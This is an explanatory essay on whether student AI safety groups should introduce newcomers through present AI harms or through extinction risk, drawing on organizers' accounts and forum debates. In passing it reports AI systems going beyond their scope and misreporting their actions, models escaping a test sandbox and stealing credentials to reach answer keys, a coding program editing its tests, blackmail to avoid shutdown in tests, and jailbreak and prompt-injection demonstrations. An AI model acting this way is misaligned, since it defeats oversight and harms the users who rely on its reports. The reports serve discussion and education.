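# How student AI safety groups introduce newcomers: present harms or extinction risk first

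## What student AI safety groups do, and what they must decide to say first

A university AI safety group is a student club about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and how to reduce them. Most exist because their founders fear that AI systems more capable than people could kill humanity or permanently take power from it. Students who walk past the club's table and hear that AI is dangerous usually think of cheating, threats to jobs, deepfakes (fabricated pictures, audio or video of real people) and chatbots that get facts wrong.

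The organizers of these groups, who are students or recent graduates, have to choose what to tell newcomers first, and they have disagreed about it since at least 2022. Some favor a gradual introduction, which starts with familiar problems and reaches the deadly ones later. Others favor a direct introduction, which tells people at first contact that the group worries about catastrophe or extinction.

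### From the club fair to a job

A student's first contact with a group is brief and takes little effort, such as seeing a poster, getting an email through a department's mailing list, or stopping at a table at the club fair. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, by Yixiong and Parv, describes the 2024–25 academic year at Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, which they help run. Mailing lists sorted by degree and major brought them the best return for the effort, followed by campus screens and word of mouth. They also like the first club fair of the year because it draws freshmen, many of whom haven't decided what to do with their lives. Groups often add a small incentive. In 2022, the effective altruism club at Georgia Tech gave a free copy of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on keeping AI under control, to anyone who filled in a one-minute form.

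The introductory fellowship comes next. It is a discussion course that lasts several weeks, usually in small groups. Participants read about how machine learning works, why a system might pursue something its makers didn't want, and what researchers are trying to do about it. Many groups adapt a syllabus from BlueDot Impact, an organization that runs AI safety courses. At Georgia Tech, each small group met for ninety minutes a week over six weeks.

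Most groups find their members through this course, though most people who take it don't become members. Yixiong and Parv report more than 160 applications and 16 cohorts of six to eight students, or 96 to 128 fellows in the year. Fewer than a fifth of fellows become engaged members, which is about 25 people at most. Yet more than 90% of the current organizers and engaged members took the course. What the group puts on its posters therefore strongly affects who applies to the one program that nearly every future organizer takes.

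Students who stay move on to research. In spring 2025 the Georgia Tech group started study sessions on technical exercises from ARENA, which trains engineers for alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend). Eight people joined in the first months. A separate call for researchers drew over 30 replies, and six projects ran that summer. Mentors are scarce, so groups also send members to outside programs. The largest is SPAR, a part-time program that pairs students with experienced researchers online. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, received 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier (Kairos, 2026).

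Some students go on to jobs in research, policy or running AI safety organizations. Kairos identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after going through its programs. The count is Kairos's own and mixes SPAR participants with student organizers, so it can't show what campus groups contributed. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a project that Kairos funds to start new groups, wrote in July 2026 that strong students fairly often go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to twelve months. It also cites a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers. Both organizations have an interest in showing that student groups matter. If even the faster cases are real, what a freshman hears from a group in September can affect where that person works a year later.

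### Growth, and who pays

In 2022 one organizer knew of only 16 student groups with significant AI safety activities, including effective altruism clubs that ran an AI reading group on the side. By that November, the same organizer estimated there were about 30. Organizers writing in 2024 put the number of AI safety groups at about 70. The early and late counts don't measure quite the same thing, but the number of groups has clearly grown. Kairos now supports over 100 organizers a semester, up from 15 when it began. Still, only 37 of the top 100 US universities have a group, by the AI Safety Seeding Initiative's count.

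Many of these groups grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Over time, much of the movement came to see reducing the risk from AI as one of the best ways, its student clubs began running AI courses, and funding followed. A Washington Post story carried by the Anchorage Daily News in July 2023 reported that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had spent nearly half a billion dollars on AI safety talent. Undergraduate leaders could get as much as $80,000 a year from it, plus up to $100,000 for their group's expenses.

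Funding terms have since become more modest, and the AI groups have drifted away from the EA ones. Open Philanthropy announced in July 2025 that it was closing its university program and handing most AI safety groups to Kairos. Under the new scheme, described in Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, a group starts with $500 and then works out a budget with a mentor. Only some graduate students can get a stipend, and EA clubs have to apply elsewhere. The source of the money hasn't changed much, though. In 2026 Kairos raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and it credits the foundation's global catastrophic risks team with shaping its plans. A group on this funding may open with deepfakes, but its funder is paying for work on catastrophic risks, and a curious student can find that out in a few minutes.

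### Harms, failures and catastrophes

The argument over what to say first needs four terms, which people often blur.

Present harms are damage that AI already does to people or society, such as bias, deepfakes, fraud and lost jobs. A current-system failure occurs when an existing AI system does something its makers did not intend. It might obey a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot past its safety rules. Or it might game its objective, as when a coding program rewarded for passing tests edits the tests.

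The other two terms concern the future and differ in scale. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes very many deaths or the breakdown of society. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the chance that humanity goes extinct or is permanently and severely disempowered. A virus designed with AI that killed a tenth of the world's people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. Extinction risk is only part of existential risk, which also includes a future where everyone lives comfortably but machines permanently make every important decision.

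A hiring tool that marks down applicants from certain neighborhoods is a present harm, and it is also a current-system failure if its makers wanted it to be fair. When criminals clone a daughter's voice to get money from her parents, there is harm but no technical failure, because the software copied the voice as its makers intended. A jailbreak can be a failure of safeguards that hurts nobody. Yixiong and Parv recount one such case from February 2025, when the Georgia Tech group showed congressional lawmakers and staff how to make ChatGPT produce information about bioweapons and reveal sensitive medical data.

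That demonstration points toward catastrophic risk, but the risk is that a chatbot helps someone who wants to kill people. Most student groups are motivated by a different fear, loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them.

Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's Ethical AI team, and other critics in the Anchorage Daily News story say the AI safety movement draws attention away from existing harms. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, answered that harms like algorithmic racism deserve a robust response and have the same cause as the larger risks, which is that systems don't behave as their programmers intended. That seems right for the hiring tool, but it fits much less well with another of the critics' examples, companies that scrape artists' work without paying, because that harm comes from what the company meant to do. An organizer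 who plans to use Levine's argument to move from present harms to existential risk therefore needs to start with a harm that the programmers didn't intend.

A harder case arose on September 28, 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization," and also faulted how it reported its work to users. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the tests found more deception than in the model's predecessor, including cases in which it did not accurately disclose its actions. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model also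 went beyond what the user had asked without checking back for directions.

By the definitions above, this is a current-system failure. It is hard to call it a present harm, since OpenAI did not release the model to the public. It is closer to loss of control than the jailbreak is, because the reported problem doesn't depend on a user trying to break the rules. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) explains why this matters in everyday use. Anyone who hands a task to an AI agent, a system that carries out steps on a computer by itself, needs to know whether it kept to the task and whether its report is reliable. People can correct an agent only if they find out what it did. If a far more capable agent had free access to the systems of a bank or a power grid, straying from its task and giving unreliable reports would be a large part of what a loss-of-control scenario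 requires.

It is less clear how far the case supports such a story. Neither IANS nor the Milwaukee Sun explains why the model misreported its work or gives a figure for how often it did. A system that cuts corners and then produces a flattering summary may have no larger plan. A skeptic can also point out that the tests caught the problem and the company acted on it. In the same weeks, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed US and Australian government websites in ways it hadn't intended. IANS notes that the reports do not establish that GPT-6.1 Astra was involved, so organizers who combine the two stories to make a better anecdote for a club fair would mislead newcomers.

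Even so, this kind of news seems to reach people. Kairos writes that many recent applicants to its programs say recent events in AI first got them interested.

### Three decisions

An organizer has to decide what to say first in at least three places: the publicity, the first session, and the group's stated purpose. A group can be direct in one of these and gradual in another.

Publicity means posters, emails and what the person at the table says. Gabriel Mukobi, who helped organize a Stanford group, emailed student lists in September 2022 about a seminar on AI safety. He wrote that success could mean a world free from disease and poverty, and that failure could unleash "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment." He also offered free boba tea to anyone who came to the half-hour introduction. As the Anchorage Daily News story points out, he did not mention EA. A group can therefore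 be open about the danger without being open about the movement behind the group.

At Georgia Tech in the same year, organizers advertised their course as a look at cutting-edge research in the context of making AI safe and beneficial for humanity. This publicity introduced the subject gradually, but the course itself was fairly frank and included existential risk on the syllabus.

Organizers must decide which risks to present in the first session. They can start by demonstrating a jailbreak and leave extinction for week three, even if the poster mentioned extinction prominently. Teachers of ordinary classes face the same choice. Steve Luby, a Stanford professor of medicine who co-teaches a freshman class on threats to human survival, rearranged his AI lessons to help students see the imminent risks, according to the Anchorage Daily News. Changing the order did not hide the subject of the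 class.

The stated purpose is what the group writes on its website and what an organizer answers when a student asks, "What is this club actually for?" The group has less freedom here than with its posters, which can change every semester, or its syllabus, which can be reordered. The founders started the group for a particular reason, and an answer that leaves it out will sound odd later. Yixiong and Parv want their group to have a reputation as "very smart and professional people working to solve an important problem." That description would suit a direct group or a gradual one, since it doesn't name the problem.

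People use evidence about one of these decisions to settle the others. In 2022, an organizer advised leaving "existential risk" out of publicity, and in a 2024 poll, most organizers favored mentioning catastrophic concerns. Both positions were about advertising, so neither settles what to teach in the first hour.

### One pitch, three ways

The publicity decision is easiest to see at a club fair, where an organizer has perhaps twenty seconds to speak. The three pitches below are invented. Each begins "Hi, we're the AI safety group" and ends "We run a six-week discussion course with free dinner. Want to sign up?" A club could use any of them without changing its syllabus.

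The first starts from present harms:

> "Employers use AI to sort job applications, and a biased tool can reject yours before a person reads it. Scammers use AI to copy people's voices. We look at who gets hurt and what would prevent the harm."

Someone who signs up after hearing this pitch will expect to discuss discrimination, fraud and the law, and perhaps expect the group to campaign for better rules. They will have heard nothing about machines more capable than people, so they will notice the change of subject if the second week is about those.

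Here is the version built on a current-system failure:

> "In September OpenAI canceled a model because in tests it did more than it was told to do and didn't report its work accurately. We study why AI systems do that and how to detect it."

This introduction presents AI safety as engineering, so a computer science student may come for the experiments alone and expect to write code fairly soon. It leaves the stakes unspecified, so the listener may be picturing annoyed customers while the speaker is thinking about the end of human control.

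And extinction risk:

> "A lot of us think AI could become more capable than people and end up killing everyone, maybe within our lifetimes. We could be wrong. But too few people are working on it, and we'd like to change that."

The student now knows why the organizers run the group, but has much less idea what they do at meetings. The student might reasonably guess protest or philosophy, but the course is mostly reading and discussion. A student who came to the fair worried about hiring software may well decide that the club doesn't deal with that and walk on to the next table.

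## The case for starting with familiar problems

Organizers who favor a gradual introduction worry about the student who hears the extinction pitch and walks on to the next table. Their argument has three premises:

1. Students engage more readily with problems they recognize.
2. Talk of extinction at first contact sounds absurd and costs the group credibility.
3. People who come in through familiar problems later come to weigh the catastrophic ones.

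A group could be right that familiar problems attract attention and build credibility, and still gain little if forty people come to talk about hiring software and never take an interest in anything else.

### Getting people into the room

In 2022 an organizer at Georgia Tech wrote a guide for students thinking of starting a group. The organizer would "probably refrain" from using "artificial general intelligence" (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) or "existential risk" in publicity, to look more mainstream. Opponents consider this not fully honest, but the organizer had a practical worry that people can easily make AI safety sound absurd.

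That spring, the author's own EA club ran a course that drew 33 participants. About 30 of them had no previous contact with the club, and around 15 of the 33 ended up planning a career in AI safety. It's hard to know how much the wording of the publicity contributed, because the guide also credits the mailing lists and the free book, and nobody ran a version of the campaign that mentioned extinction. The course itself covered existential risk, so the wording may partly explain who came, but it explains little of what they decided afterwards.

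At the Rochester Institute of Technology, an EA club advertised a discussion with a poster that read, "A.I. could exceed human intelligence within decades. Will it be used for good?" Two new people joined, far more than usual for the club. The organizer thought this was partly because RIT is a tech school. The poster mentions machines smarter than people, which isn't a familiar problem, but it doesn't mention deaths. If it helped at all, mild wording may matter more than a familiar subject.

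Some groups open with an activity. AI Safety @ UC Chile ran a contest on TensorTrust, an online game in which players attack each other's chatbot defenses with prompt injections, text that gets a language model to ignore its instructions. The organizers spoke for five minutes about the rules and the research behind the game, let everyone do the tutorial, and then had teams of four or five compete.

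Sign-ups rose from about 35 the day before to 58 a couple of hours before the start. Three of those people later applied to the introductory fellowship and got in, though the organizers weren't sure whether two of them would have applied without the contest. Eight attendees signed up for a weekend research contest, and five of them submitted an entry together. The organizers are confident that this wouldn't have happened otherwise. They ran no exit survey, which they call a mistake.

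At UC Chile, three of the 58 people who signed up became fellows, or about 5%. At Georgia Tech, Yixiong and Parv report that about half of the people who submitted work to their track on testing language models at a campus AI hackathon later took the fellowship or became engaged members. The hackathon figure counts only people who had already finished a project, while the UC Chile figure counts everyone who filled in a form. A hackathon probably identifies students who are already keen more often than it makes students keen.

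Georgia Tech also advertised a Scary Demos Night for anyone who doubted "the negative consequences of unaligned AIs." CivAI, a nonprofit that helps the public understand what AI can do, supplied three demos: one on AI-powered cyber threats, one on AI guidance for dangerous activities, and one it had not yet released. Afterwards, students interested in governance were to write proposals for using demos like these with policymakers, and technical students were to propose new demos. The announcement was written before the event, so it doesn't include turnout.

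The demos don't quite fit the invitation. The group says they show how capable individuals may cause harm. Like the jailbreak the group showed to Congress, they illustrate misuse by people rather than loss of control.

### How extinction sounds to a stranger

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Marius Hobbhahn, 2022) gives the fullest account of how starting with x-risk can hurt credibility. As a master's and then a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, Hobbhahn had between 100 and 200 conversations about AI safety, from chats at a poster to invited talks. People were less likely to take him seriously when he began with x-risk, and more likely to find the topic interesting when he began with a technical problem, such as how a system might become uncontrollable, or why researchers can't see inside a neural network well enough to explain what it does. He advises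 others to start with technical problems, and he mostly left x-risk out unless someone asked.

He thinks this is because listeners can't picture how it would happen. He is himself skeptical of claims that nuclear power plants or fertilizer overuse will end civilization, because he can't think of a detailed mechanism. A stranger who is told that AI will kill everyone, but not how, assumes that the speaker wants attention or isn't a serious researcher.

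If that's right, the problem is raising extinction without explaining the reasoning behind it. A ninety-minute session has time for that explanation, but a club-fair pitch doesn't. Hobbhahn's experience is therefore a much stronger reason to leave extinction out of a group's advertising than to leave it out of the first week.

His audience also differed from a student group's. Most of the people he talked to were doctoral students, many of them in machine learning, who had careers to protect and could follow a technical argument. He also talked to bachelor's and master's students, who were often the most receptive. Professors and postdocs were the quickest to dismiss the subject, though he met only a handful. A freshman may be less put off by talk of extinction than a professor, and also less excited by interpretability.

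Hobbhahn was not recommending that groups start with present harms either, because "uncontrollability" is a technical term for what the founders themselves fear. He kept meeting people who thought AI safety meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI, and a group that opens with biased hiring tools would confirm that impression. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, organizers at the University of British Columbia, who began with a broad definition of AI safety, now tell others to communicate precisely.

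Which opening is safe may also depend on the listener's politics. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post, who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 academics, found that those on the left often responded better to algorithmic bias and unemployment. Conservatives were often surprisingly open to x-risk, perhaps because they tend to see civilization as fragile.

*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025) recommends a technical route for graduate students, in which groups find those with relevant skills, send them relevant papers and invite them to programs. The author thinks AI may soon do most research itself, so groups should look for people who can contribute within two or three years. Papers might work because, in Hobbhahn's experience, researchers took a paper seriously, even without peer review, but tended to dismiss a blog post. A commenter doubted the choice of audience,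 arguing that people with little experience have often done some of the best work in AI safety.

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative has tried something close to this. In 2025–26 its reading group for graduate students averaged about eight people and led to one research project. Technical papers did worse with a general audience, who found talks about them narrow and hard to follow. The group is now changing its fellowship to spend less time on papers and more on why AI safety matters.

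Hobbhahn's advice is also four years old, and the embarrassment has since faded, at least among computer scientists. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe." Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to what people feel toward someone recruiting for a religion, but she now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic."

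Undergraduates' reactions are harder to interpret. In a class that JanPro describes, the professor presented existential risk as no more important than bias and environmental harm. Only two people, including JanPro, would have backed a petition from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. After an hour's discussion, more than half the students had been persuaded to take existential risk seriously.

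But in 2026 an undergraduate got a colder reception after posting a scenario about superintelligence, without comment, to computer science chat servers. One reply called language models mere prediction machines and guessed that the scenario's writers had something to sell. After some discussion, the two sides agreed only on regulation that the immediate risks already justify. Unlike the class, which had an hour and someone to argue with from the start, the people on the servers first saw the conclusion by itself.

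### From familiar problems to catastrophic ones

Starting with familiar problems may attract many newcomers, but it is much less certain that they will go on to take catastrophic risk seriously, and most of the evidence is anecdotal.

The most hopeful example comes from the University of Buenos Aires, where Luca De Leo helped start a group. At first the organizers said little about catastrophe. They described the course as an exploration of AI's risks and its effects on society, and the readings introduced heavier subjects gradually. A physics professor who came to learn how to reduce bias in her research found AI safety a much bigger subject than she had expected, and she attends regularly. Her experience offers some support for starting with familiar problems, but she is one person, and she could find the subject bigger than expected without deciding that extinction is a serious possibility.

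A student who founded an AI policy group at George Washington University in January 2026 deliberately made a similar bet. The founder believes that AI could cause human extinction, but members don't need to hold any view on AI, and the group's motto is about accelerating their policy careers. The founder would welcome it if members came to care about existential risk along the way. After one semester, the founder reported that dozens of students knew more about AI policy and that several were substantially more likely to make a career of it. Those are good results for a careers group, but they don't show how many members now worry about extinction.

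One organizer at PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, used to believe in starting with familiar problems but gave up on the approach after about a year. The organizer had thought that people who joined for any reason would eventually become concerned about extinction risk, much as people who go vegan for the environment usually come to accept the moral case. Then the administrators of the Facebook group Artists Against Generative AI shared PauseAI's material with its 80,000 members, and nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention.

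The organizer now wants PauseAI to lead with extinction in everything it does, though the campaign still uses current events. When PauseAI protested against Google DeepMind for breaking safety commitments, protesters cited extinction as a major reason to care in their signs, speeches and even their comic sketch.

This is weaker evidence against a gradual introduction than it looks, because the artists never joined and nobody learned whether they would have changed their minds later. The assumption that a familiar grievance brings people in failed here. Artists angry about companies copying their work want the copying to stop, and a pause on training larger models wouldn't obviously stop it. PauseAI also recruits the general public for a campaign, often with only a post or a placard, while a student group gets six weeks of conversation with each newcomer.

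Georgia Tech's experience is a little discouraging too. Almost everyone in the group who has completed a competitive fellowship, or who seems likely to stay in the field, expressed interest in AI safety early on. If slow conversions were common, more of these people should have become interested later. However, the organizers deliberately spend their time on members who look promising, so the slow starters may have had less help.

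### Students who feared for their jobs

The most detailed account of students' reactions to these arguments comes from an instructor who teaches global politics at an urban public university in a Democratic-leaning US state. In 2026 the instructor summarized students' views from written work that everyone submitted before class, voluntary discussions, and a day-long workshop for a student organization. The summary describes students' general views but gives few counts. Hardly any of the instructor's own students were technical, but they knew far more than a typical visitor to a club-fair table because they had heard lectures and done readings on AI risk, and nearly all had almost finished a project with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

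The students were worried about AI. At least a plurality expected that, before they graduated, AI would take the jobs they hoped for, and many raised their hands to agree that they would personally starve because of AI's effect on the economy. Yet they didn't think AI was improving quickly. They thought chatbots had been a mature product for about three years, and that new versions would keep arriving much as new iPhones do.

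Catastrophic risk struck the students as science fiction, and many also thought it was a distraction. Some suggested that the industry talks about killer robots to keep people from talking about lost jobs or the environmental damage from data centers. Students also saw the phrase "rogue AI" as a way to dodge blame, as if Ford sold a car with faulty brakes and then complained about rogue cars. They reasoned that nobody would build a machine they expected to kill them, so the companies couldn't be sincere. When the instructor asked them to assume that AI leaders were sincere, they thought this was good news, because executives who feared for their own lives might stop before ruining other people's lives.

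The students broadly supported a pause, by which they meant slowing the deployment of AI so that someone training as a translator would have time to choose another career and new graduates could gain experience before machines took the entry-level work. Companies could keep training better models in the meantime. Better models might even help, since one of the students' main worries was that somebody would put an incapable system in charge of a nuclear power plant. When pressed, the students were happy to stop the research too, again because of jobs. PauseAI could collect their signatures, but a group looking for people to study loss of control would have much more persuading to do.

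All this rested on the students' belief that AI does what people tell it to do and otherwise sits idle, so it can't have aims of its own or scheme to protect them. They discussed the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about a machine so intent on making paperclips that it extracts the iron from people's blood. They answered that any machine clever enough to do this would understand that nobody had asked for it.

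In the summer, the instructor told a class about a real case. *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in July that two of its models had broken out of a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills. The models crossed the company's network to reach the internet and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face, an AI platform that held the answers to the test. OpenAI had deliberately removed or reduced their safeguards beforehand. None of the students had heard about the case. Their reaction was roughly that OpenAI had told a model to hack and it had done so, and they didn't see why that mattered.

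That reading has some merit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, similarly told Nolan that the models stuck to their goal and followed it in the cleverest way they could find. Nolan nevertheless classes the episode as reward hacking, or gaming the objective, which he counts as a type of misalignment. OpenAI wanted to know how well the models could hack, but they pursued a high score by stealing the answers from another company. Anyone who has learned that a system can satisfy its objective while defeating the purpose behind it will see the problem at once, but a newcomer without that idea will see only a machine that followed an order.

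The students could also explain cases where a model doesn't follow instructions. If Claude Code deletes all your files, they thought, that is some mixture of user error and an ordinary defective product. So they would hold the person giving the instructions responsible when a model follows them, and consider the product faulty when it doesn't. These explanations cover nearly any failure an organizer could demonstrate. A failure is evidence of misalignment only to someone who already has the concept. These students would probably take the club-fair pitch about the canceled OpenAI model as a story about a company withdrawing a defective product.

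These students were very concerned about jobs and thought extinction sounded like a film plot, which supports the first two premises of the case for a gradual introduction. The third premise has less support, because worry about jobs didn't lead the students toward concern about catastrophic risk, and it gave many of them a reason to distrust anyone who raised the subject. The class was an imperfect test, because the students met both subjects in the same course, and people who enroll in a politics class differ from people who volunteer for an AI safety fellowship.

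The instructor also admits that the Hugging Face discussion was short and perhaps badly explained. The students had been more interested in tests in which a model uses blackmail to avoid being shut down. The instructor suspects they would also have reacted differently to a model that hacked its way to the answer key while taking a physics exam, because nobody would have asked it to hack. Organizers who want to open with a failure could choose one like that, and first explain how training can leave a system with an objective its makers never intended.

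A recent graduate who knew mostly computer science students said the distraction view was common among classmates. Another instructor, who also taught undergraduates about AI at a state school that year, didn't remember hearing it much. That instructor focused on the dangers of AI, especially existential risk. Many of the students were skeptical, and many found *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, hard to believe, but the arguments for existential risk convinced some of them.

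## The case for stating the catastrophic concern at once

Organizers who favor a direct introduction make two independent arguments. The first is that it is dishonest for someone who thinks AI may kill everyone to let a newcomer believe the main worry is something else. The second is that a real chance of extinction within our lifetimes is reason enough to care, so organizers don't need to build up to it. An organizer can accept the first argument and still expect the direct introduction to put people off.

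### Managing the newcomer

Quadratic Reciprocity, a pseudonymous EA Forum writer who had spent time organizing a university EA group, made the honesty argument in a short post. The post is probably from 2023, because someone replied that the wider world had been talking about AI existential risk for only the past several months.

In the post, Quadratic Reciprocity complains about community builders who thought AI existential risk was a really big problem but too weird to mention to new members. They introduced people to global health and animal welfare first. When they got to AI, they began with misuse, to earn enough trust for the rest. Quadratic Reciprocity would not have objected if these had been the organizers' real priorities, but in a couple of cases they were deliberately warming people up to the "crazy" idea. The writer also feared that organizers who stopped hiding existential risk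 would start playing "persuasion games" about something else, such as how sure they were that a particular course or job would help.

A community builder replied that the matter was more complicated. The builder also disliked bringing people in on false premises, but had run booths at club fairs, where "a couple sentences is all I am going to get." Most people, the builder said, need to hear an idea several times in different ways before they take it seriously, and the builder had needed this too. Politicians and public health officials also choose their words, and the builder didn't think that had to be called a game. The builder thought "there's a decent chance AI could kill us all" and "we aren't taking the risks of AI seriously enough" conveyed a similar idea.

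Saying that AI poses risks is not quite equivalent to saying that it could cause human extinction. A student who worries only about deepfakes would agree with the milder statement without learning that the speaker is worried about extinction.

Quadratic Reciprocity answered that an organizer doesn't have to speak for a movement. You can tell students what you like about it and where other members disagree with you. Adjusting your words until people do what you want might be justified in policy work, but a student group is looking for people who think well. Its organizers should therefore say what they believe and why, "even and especially if" their reasons "sound dumb," and then find out where the other person disagrees.

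The builder is right that two sentences are too few to make an argument. But "a lot of us think AI could kill everyone" is only one sentence, so a lack of time doesn't explain why that sentence should be left out.

The point about needing repetition is stronger, and Quadratic Reciprocity's own history supports it. In 2019 the writer dismissed AI existential risk without looking at the arguments, because it sounded weird, and still thinks that was reasonable in the circumstances. But the writer now thinks it was a mistake to keep quiet about the doubts for fear of seeming dumb in front of friends who had thought about it more. Organizers can make it easier for newcomers to voice doubts by asking for objections, whichever risk they present first.

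The exchange suggests that an order of topics is acceptable if it reflects what the speaker really thinks or what the listener needs in order to follow, but suspect if it works only while the newcomer doesn't know its purpose. An organizer who opens with reward hacking because the argument about loss of control makes little sense without it could print that reason on the syllabus and lose nothing. An organizer who spends three weeks on chatbots and bioweapons to earn newcomers' trust before raising extinction would undermine that plan by disclosing it.

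The case is harder to make for newcomers who might be scared off. One EA organizer, who came from vegan advocacy, took a six-week fellowship that spent only one week on the long-term future. They now take the subject very seriously, but they think more of it at the start might have driven them away because of the "overwhelming weirdness and cultish vibes." Another organizer disagreed, saying that people can find the subject as off-putting in week three as in week one, and that new members would see AI jobs on the movement's job boards and wonder why nobody had mentioned it. That organizer's group kept its AI week and made the career readings optional. This seems a decent approach, because everyone is introduced to the subject and can choose how much of it to read.

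### The charge of bait-and-switch

Critics outside the movement make the same complaint with less sympathy. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that EA's founders planned from the start to use global poverty to recruit people and then turn them toward AI. She relies on years of the movement's forum posts and on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who distinguishes a public-facing EA about poverty from a core EA about existential risk.

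Some of the posts describe a practice of playing down existential risk in public. In 2011 an influential member told a high-school student that a new careers organization was right to talk about "lives saved" in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk." Scott Alexander, a blogger who supports AI safety work, wrote in 2015 that its proponents agreed "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces." Jan Kulveit joined in 2016 and was glad to find that the core members cared most about existential risk, but he wrote that the gap between the public material and what those members believed felt, with some exaggeration, like "a conspiracy or a church."

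Other posts prove much less. In 2012 Will MacAskill, one of the founders, observed that new members tend to start with poverty or animals and often come to accept the arguments about existential risk. That would also happen if nobody hid anything and the arguments were good. The idea of a plan that everyone followed also sits badly with a 2019 guide, which Weiss-Blatt quotes, that told EA members to mention a wide range of causes so that nobody would feel baited. (The guide does show that the movement knew people might.)

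An AI safety group can't recruit students with another cause and then switch to AI, because its name already mentions AI. A student who signs up over deepfakes and reaches extinction in week three has seen a smaller change of subject than one who signed up to buy malaria nets. But the organizers in Quadratic Reciprocity's post did make the larger switch, and many of today's AI groups grew out of EA clubs. The bait-and-switch charge is fair against an independent group when its publicity would lead a reasonable student to expect a different course. An example would be a club that advertises with hiring tools and voice scams, then spends five weeks out of six on superintelligence.

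### Whether a small chance is enough

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, made the sufficiency argument in 2022. He was arguing against EA courses that began with longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, rather than clubs that begin with deepfakes. Nanda argued that if there is at least a 1% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe in his lifetime, and at least a 0.1% chance that a pandemic does, this already justifies most of what the movement tells people to do, on most reasonable moral views. He thinks newcomers will accept only so many weird ideas in an introduction, so it should focus on the claim about risk. In the comments, he summarized his case as a 1% chance of extinction in his lifetime, from a problem that fewer than 500 people were working on.

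A student group can explain extinction risk without first making an argument about the distant future, because a freshman who has no opinion about that future still has a stake in the next fifty years.

One commenter objected that you need a good plan for improving a problem as well as evidence that it's important. Plenty of people in the field doubt that most safety research lowers the risk, and many think careless work could raise it. The pitch also does little to persuade someone who already works on factory farming and considers that important and neglected too.

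Another commenter put numbers on the difficulty. If $100 billion lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 56 million lives in expectation, counting seven generations of eight billion people, at about $1,780 each. The commenter's figure for a good malaria program was $4,500 per life, which is in the same range given how uncertain the first number is. Someone else thought that less than $10 billion would achieve the same reduction, making each life at least ten times cheaper to save. Both start from the same danger but differ over how much the money can reduce it, which nobody knows very well.

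A later critic applied the same reasoning to a pause in AI development. If AI poses a 2% risk of death to each person and a ten-year pause would halve it, the pause lowers each person's chance of death by one percentage point. But if AI would otherwise have brought medicine good enough to prevent the deaths that occur in those ten years, the delay would lead to about 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of everyone alive. That assumption about medicine is very generous, but Nanda agreed that his argument can't support a long pause for a small reduction in risk. He thinks it does support far more technical research.

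A pitch that opens with extinction risk can lead a student to ask what anyone can do about it, so the organizer should have an answer ready. Groups that start with present harms and introduce extinction risk gradually face the same question a few weeks later.

Citing a 1% risk can also backfire. One commenter wrote that they basically stop listening to any sentence that begins "but if there's even a 1% chance that." Nanda used 1% because the argument holds even at that probability. He put the chance that AI causes extinction in his lifetime at 10 to 20%, so a newcomer who heard only the 1% figure would underestimate how likely he thinks it is.

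### How frank talk goes over

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025) thinks that people do a lot of damage when they fall back on talking about small probabilities. By courage he means naming what you think is the real problem in plain language. This is about content rather than tone, and you can still tell a senator that he doesn't have to agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, has changed his public approach a good deal. In 2015 he was telling EA members that existential risk "cannot be the public face of EA."

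He argues mainly that advocates who speak frankly get a better reception than they expect. At one dinner he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official, but the boldest claim anyone made was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

Soares reports that he and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their book. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He also acknowledges that cold emails to famous people mostly went unanswered and that most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised the book privately.

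This is decent evidence that senior people will consider the risk of extinction when someone argues for it at length, but weaker evidence about how students will respond at a club fair. The endorsers had a whole book to read, many came through personal connections, and none was a nineteen-year-old choosing which club to join. Earlier evidence was also ambiguous. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, a friend of Soares who helped draft it concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because politicians took it for ordinary red tape, though he admits that the episode fit both views.

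In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, Soares gives more reasons against opening with lesser issues, again with policy and the public in mind. One is that arguments about a problem you consider secondary tend to come out slightly wrong, and listeners notice and decide that you're either confused or hiding something. This should apply on campus too, especially among students who already suspect the industry of using talk of killer robots as a distraction.

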